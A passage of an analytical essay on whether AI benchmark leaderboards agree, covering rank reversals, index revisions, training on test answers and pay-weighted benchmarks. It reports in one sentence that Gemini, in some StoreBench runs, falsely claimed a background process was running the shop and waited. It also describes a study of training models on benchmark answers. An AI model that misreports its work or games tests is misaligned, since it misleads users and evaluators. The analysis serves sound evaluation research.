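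The researchers also checked how often the best English model on each suite lost its lead in another language. Another model beat the English winner in 109 of 232 combinations of suite and language, but the difference was statistically significant in only 56. Even 56 may be somewhat too high, because they compared the English winner with whichever rival scored best and did not adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons.

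The largest change in a single model's rank seems too big to be noise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranks eighth on the main suite but first on a collection of exams written in local languages. It scores 0.600 on those exams, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Perplexity's pplx-decider comes second with 0.536. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.01. The Perplexity model ranks first on the main suite but on only two of the other eight suites.

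### Three weightings of 304 models

In a long ranking, a model can move many places while switching order with only a small share of the other models. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on Chinese-language questions in seven areas, including medicine, law and reasoning. They ranked the models three times, with weights that favoured language, professional knowledge, or reasoning and mathematics. A model's highest and lowest ranks differed by 11.4 places on average, and 23 percent of models moved by at least 20 places. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when the weights favoured language and twelfth when they favoured reasoning and mathematics.

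Fang and colleagues describe this as severe instability. But if the three rankings were random, a model's highest and lowest ranks would differ by about 152 places. The conversion from places to Spearman's rho that worked for mutual funds gives a rho of about 0.99 for a typical shift of 11.4 places among 304 models. The three rankings must have been very similar overall, with many small moves between neighbours. Even so, a move from first to twelfth is large for anybody choosing the best model.

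The researchers also tried to rule out noise. Their system normally saves money by asking each model only some of the questions, so they gave 50 models the full set. The average shift fell only from 11.4 places to 10.8, and they attributed the rest to real differences in ability. That conclusion is too strong, because asking every question removes only the error from skipping some, and the full set is still a sample of all possible questions. Shifts among 50 models are also not comparable with shifts among 304, and it is unclear from the paper which list the 10.8 places refer to.

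### Leaders that stay in first place

Some models rank first under every weighting that researchers have tried. On *StoreBench*, the simulated online shop, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first under all three sets of weights, scoring 0.03 to 0.04 higher than Claude Opus 4.8. These weightings could not have changed the leader, because DeepSeek has the highest scores for business results and reliability, and all seven models have a perfect score for continuity.

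Changing the scenarios is a harder test of the ranking. DeepSeek and Claude Opus each lead in four of the benchmark's eleven short scenarios, Claude Fable 5 leads in two and Qwen3.8-Max in one. DeepSeek would stay first if any one scenario were removed. Claude Opus would lead by 0.681 to 0.680 if the two scenarios where DeepSeek beats it by the most (steady trading and rebuilding a shop from scratch) were both removed. That is practically a tie, and an analyst would have to choose those two scenarios deliberately to get it.

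The leader in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger margin. Four inexpensive models took part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, with ten attempts at each. The overall score combines how much of an experiment the model completed, how accurate it was and how closely its behaviour matched human patterns. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 58.6 out of 100, and Kimi K2.5 came second with 44.2. Gemini led under all four sets of weights, including one that counted only the match with human patterns. It also led in all 2,000 recalculations, in which Fernandez and colleagues randomly resampled the ten attempts.

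Gemini came last of the four models in a game about combining elements to make new ones, and Kimi beat it in a foraging experiment. But based on average scores for attempts with enough data to score properly, putting Kimi ahead would require dropping at least four of the ten experiments.

The order below first place was less secure because it depended on which attempts were counted, a choice unrelated to the weights. A Qwen model that abandoned many experiments early ranked fourth when every attempt counted and third when only attempts with enough data counted. Single attempts could also be misleading, because in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model scored zero for human patterns on some attempts and above zero on others.

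### Close rivals and wide gaps

We can check whether reversals happen mainly between close rivals if we know the score gap between the two models in each pair. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) publishes enough scores to do this. It uses simulated conversations to test ten models on 809 measures. Some measures check for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and others check that a model avoids harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. The two kinds of measure give similar rankings (Spearman's rho = 0.94).

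Four of the 45 pairs change order between the two rankings. All four are pairs of close rivals:

| Gap on helpful behaviour | Pairs | Reversed on harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 points | 9 | 4 |
| More than 2.5 points | 36 | 0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash leads Qwen3.8 27B by 0.7 points on helpful behaviour and trails it by 0.6 on avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used the same kind of conversation and the same automated judge for both sets of measures, so these two rankings probably agree more than rankings from two unrelated suites would.

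The reweighting of *StoreBench* fits the same pattern, since the only two models that changed order were 0.014 apart beforehand. Sha and Zhao's leaderboard probably fits it too, at least when only MMLU-Pro is removed.

When the task itself changes, much larger gaps can reverse. On the main suite in *XDecideBench*, GPT-6 Luna scored at least 0.12 below pplx-decider, more than a third of the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. It still beat pplx-decider on the local exams. *XDecideBench* examined two possible causes, the wording of the answer options and the use of translated questions, and found that neither explained the changes in ranking.

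*StoreBench* tested the models in short scenarios and also had them run the shop for a simulated year, using different software to connect them to it. DeepSeek narrowly stayed first, but 5 of the 21 pairs of models changed order. Muse Spark 1.2 was last in the short scenarios, 0.165 behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, but finished 0.366 ahead of Gemini in the year-long test. In four of its nine year-long attempts, Gemini claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited instead of acting. In the other five it averaged 0.80, still slightly below Muse Spark's overall average of 0.86. Reweighting the three components of the short scenarios could not have put Muse Spark ahead, because Gemini scored at least as high on all of them.

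## Do published AI capability indices agree on the leading model?

Published indices often rank different models first. In five comparisons from April to November 2026, the model that led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also led a second ranking only twice. The firm's revisions to its index have also reordered models, mostly ones that had been within three points of each other. Unlike fund managers, AI developers can also train a model for the tests it will be evaluated on.

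### Nine tests and six leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, but no model led all nine tests. All three ran at "max" effort, the setting that lets a model reason the most before it answers.

| Test | Weight | Private questions or answers | Leader at launch |
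|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal) | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
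| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Opus 5.5 led on tests that carry 40 percent of the index's weight. It scored 46 percent to Astra's 42 on FrontierCode but trailed Astra 59 to 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode carries 15 percent of the weight. If Opus's overall lead was exactly one point, moving 12.5 percentage points of that weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would have erased the lead.

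Opus 5.5 lost first place the next day because of a new model, not a new test. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led four of the nine tests but was not the best at coding or knowledge work. By 18 November, Carbon had also lost first place. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon third with 61, one point above Carbon and behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that Fable 5.2 was first with 65.

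Each score depends on the effort setting used. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at max effort but only 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than the gaps between the leading models, so a buyer who plans to run a model cheaply may need a different ranking from the published one. More reasoning raises a model's score without changing the model, much as borrowing raises a fund's alpha without changing the manager.

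### The same models on other rankings

The table shows where the leader of the Intelligence Index stood on a second ranking at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Leader of the Intelligence Index | Its place on another ranking |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort) | 6th of 1,064 on a rating pooled from many benchmarks |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 4th on LiveBench |
| 9 September | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied | Tied for 1st on the Coding Agent Index |
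| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2nd on the Coding Agent Index |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st on BenchAlign's reasoning ranking |

The LiveBench result conflicts fairly directly with Artificial Analysis's ranking, since both cover several subjects. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) gives Fable 5 a LiveBench score of 78.31, with 93.90 for mathematics and 78.57 for coding. However, the two rankings may not be based on quite the same system, because Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, while the LiveBench entry lists only Fable 5 at xhigh effort.

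The Coding Agent Index is a different kind of comparison, because Artificial Analysis publishes it too and designed it to cover only coding. On 28 October, Carbon led Opus 5.5 59 to 58 on the Intelligence Index but trailed it 59 to 62 on the Coding Agent Index. Both results can be correct, and they conflict only if the reader wants a single answer to which model is best.

Doroshenko's newsletter combines many benchmarks into a single Elo score. A small calculation can check how well this pooled rating agrees with the Intelligence Index, using index scores that MEO Advisors republished on 7 June.

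| Model | Intelligence Index, 7 June | Place on the pooled rating, April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 6th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 13th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 14th |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 8th |

Two of the six pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. That is low, but both reversals are between GPT-5.4 and models that led it by at most half a point on the Intelligence Index. The pooled rating also unexpectedly places GPT-5.5 at medium effort above the same model at high effort, most likely because the two settings were run on different tests. Four models are too few to estimate reliably how well two indices agree.

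Two indices published a few weeks apart can have different leaders simply because a company released a new model in between. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

### Five days in September

Artificial Analysis's revisions to its tests are natural experiments because many of the models stay the same. The best documented revision took place in September 2026. On 3 September, Willison (2026) quoted the firm's first assessment of the newly released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, five points behind Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

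The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which leading models had no room left to improve. Astra now ranked second, four points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3 followed on 7 September. The older score for Opus 5 in this table is from Artificial Analysis's August update.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
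|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | above Astra | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

In less than a week, Astra went from joint last of these five models to joint first. It overtook Opus 5 and Muse Spark and drew level with Fable 5.1.

The published test scores account for most of Astra's new six-point lead over Sol. Astra led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced an easier version. The test has a weight of 10 percent, so it added 1.9 points to Astra's lead on the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports a 9-point lead on AutomationBench-AA and a 4-point lead on GDP.pdf, which added another 0.4 points each. All three tests were new to the index that month. AA-Omniscience, which was already in the index, added about 2.5 points.

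Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's on GDPval-AA, an older set of office tasks that stayed in version 4.3. Keeping different tests could have left the two models much closer.

Besides changing the tests in its September revisions, Artificial Analysis raised the weight on private tests, corrected answer keys and re-anchored its Elo scales. Its August update gives a rough idea of how much grading alone can affect the results. The firm replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, and although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the same models stayed at the top.

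### Four revisions and 24 pairs

Three other revisions in 2026 allow similar comparisons, though with fewer models or less careful records.

Gemini 3 Pro fell from joint first to third in January, when version 4.0 of the index replaced version 3.0. VentureBeat reported that the firm removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Aigazine lists the old scores as 73 for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported the new scores as 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini.

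Fable 5 stayed first after the June revision, and Opus 4.8 stayed just ahead of GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Lower in the ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It had trailed 51.5 to 53.8 before the revision and led 44 to 42 after it.

At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53, one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. On version 5 of the index, in October, Argon scored 50, behind Sol at 55 and Astra at 57. Version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, each with 15 percent of the weight.

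The next table counts what happened to every pair of models whose order is known before and after a revision. It leaves out Fable 5, which was ahead of the other models both before and after the June revision.

| Revision | Models | Same order | Reversed | Tie made or broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, to version 4.0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June, to version 4.1 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| September, to version 4.3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
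| October, to version 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 5 | 5 |

Five of 24 pairs changed order, or about 21 percent. Four of the ten pairs that had been one to three points apart reversed. None of the nine pairs with larger gaps did, although two became ties. The other five pairs were tied beforehand or involve Muse Spark 1.3, whose earlier score is known only to be higher than Astra's. So a lead of two or three points could easily reverse in the next revision, while a lead of six has held so far.

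These are mostly leading models that somebody chose to write about, so the reversal rate for the whole list is probably lower. The before and after scores can also be weeks apart. The overlap between versions disappears quickly. On 2 November, Raschka could find version 5 scores for only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page on the firm's site.

No revision moved a sole leader below a model it had outscored. Fable 5.1 came closest, when its five-point lead over Astra became a tie.

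The size of the gaps changed more than the order, as it did when Glosten and Jagannathan switched stock indices. The best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was three points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Readers who use the index to judge how far open models lag would have reached quite different conclusions a few weeks apart. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models already available for download were 26 points behind.

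### The weight on not guessing

AA-Omniscience shows how much a ranking can depend on the weight given to a single property. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guessed, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. Later that autumn, the rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 59 percent, nearly 15 times as high, for GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort, the second-placed model on the index.

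The difference has little effect on the index. In Artificial Analysis's methodology, accuracy on the test has a weight of 10 percent, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 percent:

contribution to the index = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The 55-point difference between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore worth 2.75 index points. A model that declined every question would get 5 index points from this test, and so would one that answered half the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Which of these two models is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A lawyer looking for precedents might much prefer the first, while somebody brainstorming quiz questions would prefer the second.

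A modest change in the weight on not guessing could reorder the leading models. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent in October, 48 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's in November. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index, so its score was between Neon's 61 and Fable's 65, or one to five points above Carbon's. By Foster and colleagues' formula, Carbon would tie with GPT-6.2 Astra if the weight on not guessing rose from 5 percent to between 7 and 14 percent and the other weights shrank in proportion.

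A property that the index leaves out, such as cost, has a weight of zero. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 on version 5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, but its lower cost did not raise its score.

### A question that both indices answer the same way

Some conclusions do not depend on which index a researcher uses. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the language models tested in academic papers were behind the best publicly available model at the time. The study kept 18,574 papers from 112,303 search results. Its main measure was Epoch's index, which could be applied to 12,668 of those papers.

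The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same index. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. The gap was smaller, at 3.52 points, in the 746 papers that gave their test dates and used a model with an Epoch score.

When Gringras and Salahshoor replaced Epoch's index with Artificial Analysis's, two of their main findings kept the same sign. The results on reversals suggest why. Researchers often test small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini, and almost any broad suite will rank those well below the leading model. Which model ranks first also matters little, because the gaps between the leaders are small compared with the gap between them and the models in a typical paper. However, keeping the same sign is an easy test to pass. It does not show that the two indices agree on the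 size of the gap, and their scales use different units.

The same audit found that researchers often omit the details needed to place a result on any index. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text gave the test date. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was switched on. Effort settings can change a model's score on Artificial Analysis's index by more than 20 points, so readers of a paper that omits them may not be able to tell which version of the model it measured.

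### The results that developers announce

A developer announcing a model can choose which test results to feature. In October 2026, six models each led at least one of the index's nine tests, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot could all truthfully claim a top score.

Chance makes such claims easier still. Suppose a model is somewhat worse than its rival and has only a 25 percent chance of beating it on any one test. If the results on nine tests are independent, the chance that it wins at least one is

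1 − 0.75⁹ = 0.92

Real results are correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but a developer can also draw on far more than nine tests.

Even a single test can support opposite headlines that are both true. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but did worse than other leading models on hallucination.

The launch of Fable 5 shows how much the choice of test can affect how strong a model looks. According to AI Updates, in Anthropic's announcement Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, almost 22 points above GPT-5.5's 58.6 percent. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by about five points, and on LiveBench three models ranked above Fable 5. A company may feature a coding test simply because its customers write code, so these differences don't prove that Anthropic hid weaker results.

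Broader evidence from 2026 suggests that developers are disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 over two releases. The index covers much more than test results, so the fall is only indirect evidence of selective reporting.

An outside index with a fixed suite moves this choice from the developer to the firm that builds the index, which is an improvement if the firm has no stake in which model wins. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had deliberately held back updates to keep its index stable during major launches. It then released version 4.2 the day after Astra's first scores came out, citing the fast pace of recent releases. A reader who checked the index on 3 September got a different impression of Astra from one who checked on the 4th.

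### Training for the tests

A fund manager's decisions barely affect the index that investors use to judge the fund. A manager who knows the index can choose assets that do well against it, as Fund Q does by holding bonds against an all-stock proxy, but this choice doesn't change the returns on the stocks and bonds. A fund that copies the index gains no advantage, since its alpha is zero before costs, whereas a developer who copies the answers to a test can get full marks.

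In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained language models on the questions and answers from HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests from Stanford. The models were small and old, with fewer than 250 million parameters. The researchers left one test out of the training at a time to see whether each model had learned anything general.

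One of the models, a version of BART with 69 million parameters, was trained on nine of the tests and then beat the best score on the public leaderboard on all nine. For example, it scored 88.5 percent on MMLU and 98.0 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9 and 95.6 percent. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, it scored zero, compared with 97.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

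Averaging the ten scores would not have revealed the problem. BART averages 83.7, while an imaginary model with the best leaderboard score on each test would average 76.7.

This weakens the protection that dominance gives. In the example with four models, C was last on every test, so no choice of weights could move it out of last place. C's developer could still put C first by training it on the test answers. The weights and tests would stay the same, but the scores would no longer measure what they did before.

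Hasan and colleagues built a worst case and acknowledge that it is unlikely to resemble normal practice. A model that scored zero on an unfamiliar test would not mislead anyone for long. The more realistic worry is that a developer trains a capable model on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Its scores would then overstate its general ability by a few points, which is enough to reorder the leading models.

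The usual defence against training for the tests is to keep questions or answers private. Private tests made up 20 percent of the Intelligence Index in version 4.1, 40 percent in 4.2, 45 percent in 4.3 and 60 percent in version 5. If some developers had been training heavily for the public tests, their models' scores should have fallen relative to others as this share rose.

Open-weights models lost ground in version 5. Training for public tests does not explain the wider gap between them and the leaders, because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. Kimi K3.1 Pro got its only first place on a public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68 for Opus 5.5. A more likely explanation is that version 5 gave more weight to things these models were bad at.

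Keeping questions private does not prevent a developer from practising on similar ones. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience questions, calibrated so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. The sample helps outsiders understand the test, but it also gives developers good practice material. Because the rest of the questions are private, outside researchers cannot check them for mistakes. In October the firm revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, which it had been using to rank models for months.

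## Could AI tests be weighted by economic value?

Several benchmarks attach a price to every task, so an index builder could weight AI tests by what people pay for the work. These weights can be useful for questions about money, such as how much freelance work a model could take over, and they do change the order of some models. But they lack the justification that market-value weights have in finance, because the prices change as AI improves and AI users have no reason to want the same mix of abilities.

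### Why market values have authority

Finance theory gives a reason to weight assets by their total market value. Roll retells a short proof by Fischer Black that the market portfolio is efficient if all investors agree about the prospects of every asset and each of them holds an efficient portfolio. Every efficient portfolio is a mix of any two efficient portfolios with different average returns, so we can describe each investor's holdings as amounts of two such portfolios, E and F. If one investor has $48,000 in E and $12,000 in F, and another has $12,000 in E and $28,000 in F, together they hold $60,000 of E and $40,000 of F. That is another mix of the same two portfolios, so it is efficient too. The same reasoning applies to any number of investors, and the combined holdings of all investors are the market portfolio.

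Every asset has an owner, so all investors' portfolios added together contain each asset in proportion to its market value. No analyst has to choose these weights, and they don't depend on how the assets are divided. If a company worth $10 billion splits into two companies worth $5 billion each, their combined weight in the market is the same as the original company's. But splitting a coding benchmark in two raises the weight on coding in any suite that counts all benchmarks equally.

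The proof fails if investors disagree. Each might hold a portfolio that looks efficient only to its owner, and the combined portfolio might not look efficient to anyone. Roll points out that Black's proof needs shared beliefs, and cites Eugene Fama's argument that no market model without them is testable. Value weights are therefore justified only to the extent that investors share the same beliefs, which is an unrealistic assumption.

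Even so, the market portfolio has a true composition, whether or not anyone can observe it, and a proxy can differ from it. If housing were 30 percent of the world's wealth and an index left it out, its weight for housing would be 30 percentage points too low, and better data on house prices would help correct the error.

### No true weights for a test suite

AI tests have no equivalent of market values against which to check a suite's weights. If a suite contains no translation test, its builder may have thought translation unimportant or may have had no good test available. Artificial Analysis says its index covers "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", but it gives its four categories equal weight, and actual usage is very unlikely to be split so evenly. The weights look like a reasonable judgement about what a balanced index should contain rather than a measurement of usage.

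Convenience also affects which tests exist. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that 38 percent reused existing benchmarks or exams. Only about half came with a justification that they measured what they were supposed to. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. A valuable ability that is hard to grade can therefore easily get no weight.

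This seems to put AI indices in a worse position than market proxies. Economists who disagree about the S&P 500 can at least agree that it stands in for the market portfolio of all assets and argue about how far off it is, but people who disagree about the weight on coding have no underlying quantity to compare it with.

One reply is that an index only has to serve a stated use. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues for asking which decision a benchmark is valid for and how serious a mistake would be. Koyejo's best example is a study in which researchers wrote new questions for ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The old test was therefore reliable enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but not for a regulator who needed the real error rate.

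The reply works well for a user who can describe the use. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent, as Hong and colleagues report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in a later round no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its capability index. An employer knows how its staff spend their time, so it can judge whether the weights for such a test are right.

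A general index is meant for everyone, so its weights can't be based on how any one person divides their time among tasks. The closest equivalent is to weight each task by what people across the whole economy pay for it.

(For ranking funds, finance's advantage is smaller than it looks, since even a complete market portfolio would not settle which manager is best.)

### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct attempt to test AI on paid work is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, mostly collected from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, the finished work, and the time and cost of producing it. The median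 project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but some cost more than $10,000.

Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects for which the majority says yes. It counts every project equally, whatever the price. Mazeika and colleagues separately report dollars earned, which adds up the freelancers' prices for the projects where the AI succeeded. Here are both measures for the agents they tested in 2025, with the number of projects calculated from the percentages.

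| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus ranks first by both projects completed and money earned. Weighting by pay breaks the tie between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reverses the order of one of the 15 pairs, because GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more. The reversal is weak evidence, since one more success on a $400 project would have put Grok 4 back ahead of GPT-5.

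Weighting by pay had a clearer effect on the size of the scores. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned 1.2 percent of the $143,991 on offer. The six projects it completed were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole collection.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an automation rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the rate of its nearest rivals in the table. The last column shows general index scores from the same month. The scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026).

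| Model | Remote Labor Index | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 57 |

The order is the same. The percentages match 99, 51 and 50 of 240 projects, so Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra by one project. In October, Epoch's capability index had those two models level and Fable 5.1 below them. Fable 5.1 is below them here too, at 17.9 percent.

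The summer results also ranked Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same order as the general Intelligence Index did in June. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, lists them at 16.1, 8.3 and 6.3 percent. However, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and the other two only $50. On a median project worth $200, a run that used the whole $150 would save the client $50. The automation rate does not subtract the cost of running the model, as a true measure of economic value would.

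Anthropic's table contains only automation rates, so ranking the models by pay could produce a different order. Opus 5.5 could overtake Fable 5.2 only if its 51 successes were worth nearly twice as much on average as Fable's 99. If Fable completed every project that Opus did, no set of prices could put Opus ahead. Prices could much more easily reverse the order of Opus and GPT-6 Astra, which are only one project apart.

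### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses economic statistics to choose the occupations its tasks come from. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

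Each task's dollar value is the time it takes multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. The main score is the share of tasks on which expert graders, who don't know which work came from a model, judge the model's work to be at least as good as a professional's. It doesn't use the dollar values. The published set has five tasks for every occupation, so a high wage bill helps an occupation get into the test but doesn't increase its weight. An equivalent stock index would select the largest companies and give them equal weight.

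Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall, matching or beating the professionals on 47.6 percent of tasks. GPT-5 did better on plain-text tasks, while Claude did better on formats such as spreadsheets and slides. For a buyer who needs only text, GPT-5 should therefore rank above Claude.

Patwardhan and colleagues also report results by task length. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer. Longer tasks are generally worth more, so weighting by pay would probably lower every model's score, as it did for the freelance projects. It would change the ranking only if some models' scores fell faster than others' as tasks got longer.

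Pay weighting would also make the scores much noisier, because a few expensive tasks would carry so much of the weight. If results are about equally variable at all prices, then

equivalent number of equally weighted tasks = number of tasks ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of value ÷ average value)²)

In the full set, the average task is worth $391, with a standard deviation of $1,297. Weighted by pay, the 1,320 tasks would give a score no more precise than one from 110 equally weighted tasks. For the 220 published tasks, the equivalent number is 67. The most expensive task in the full set, worth $32,029, would have 6 percent of the weight, compared with less than a tenth of a percent under equal weighting. An index builder could compensate by adding more tasks, but grading a single comparison takes an expert more than an hour on average.

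### SWE-Lancer

A third benchmark, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, comes closer to weighting tasks by real pay. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, describes it as a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork with total payouts of over $1 million. In some jobs the model writes code, from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In others it acts as a manager and chooses between technical proposals.

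Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the coding jobs and 44.9 percent of the managerial ones, and earned about $403,000. These figures cover only one model, so they don't show whether weighting by pay would change the ranking of several models. The weights are as concentrated as in GDPval. A $32,000 job accounts for about 3 percent of the total pay, roughly 45 times its share if all jobs counted equally.

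SWE-Lancer's prices can be used to weight software jobs against one another, but they don't help weight software against law or medicine, which is the harder question for a general index.

### Another idea of value

People who agree that tests should be weighted by economic value may still disagree about what economic value means. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark partly in reaction to GDPval. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to select areas by share of GDP, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. They include 206 tasks from areas where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and AI research, and deliberately leave out government and real estate.

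GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx with 19.3 percent, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4 percent, the reverse of their order on the Intelligence Index. Kan and colleagues warn that safety filters lower both models' scores by blocking some tasks, so they publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. An OpenAI model also leads the second ranking.

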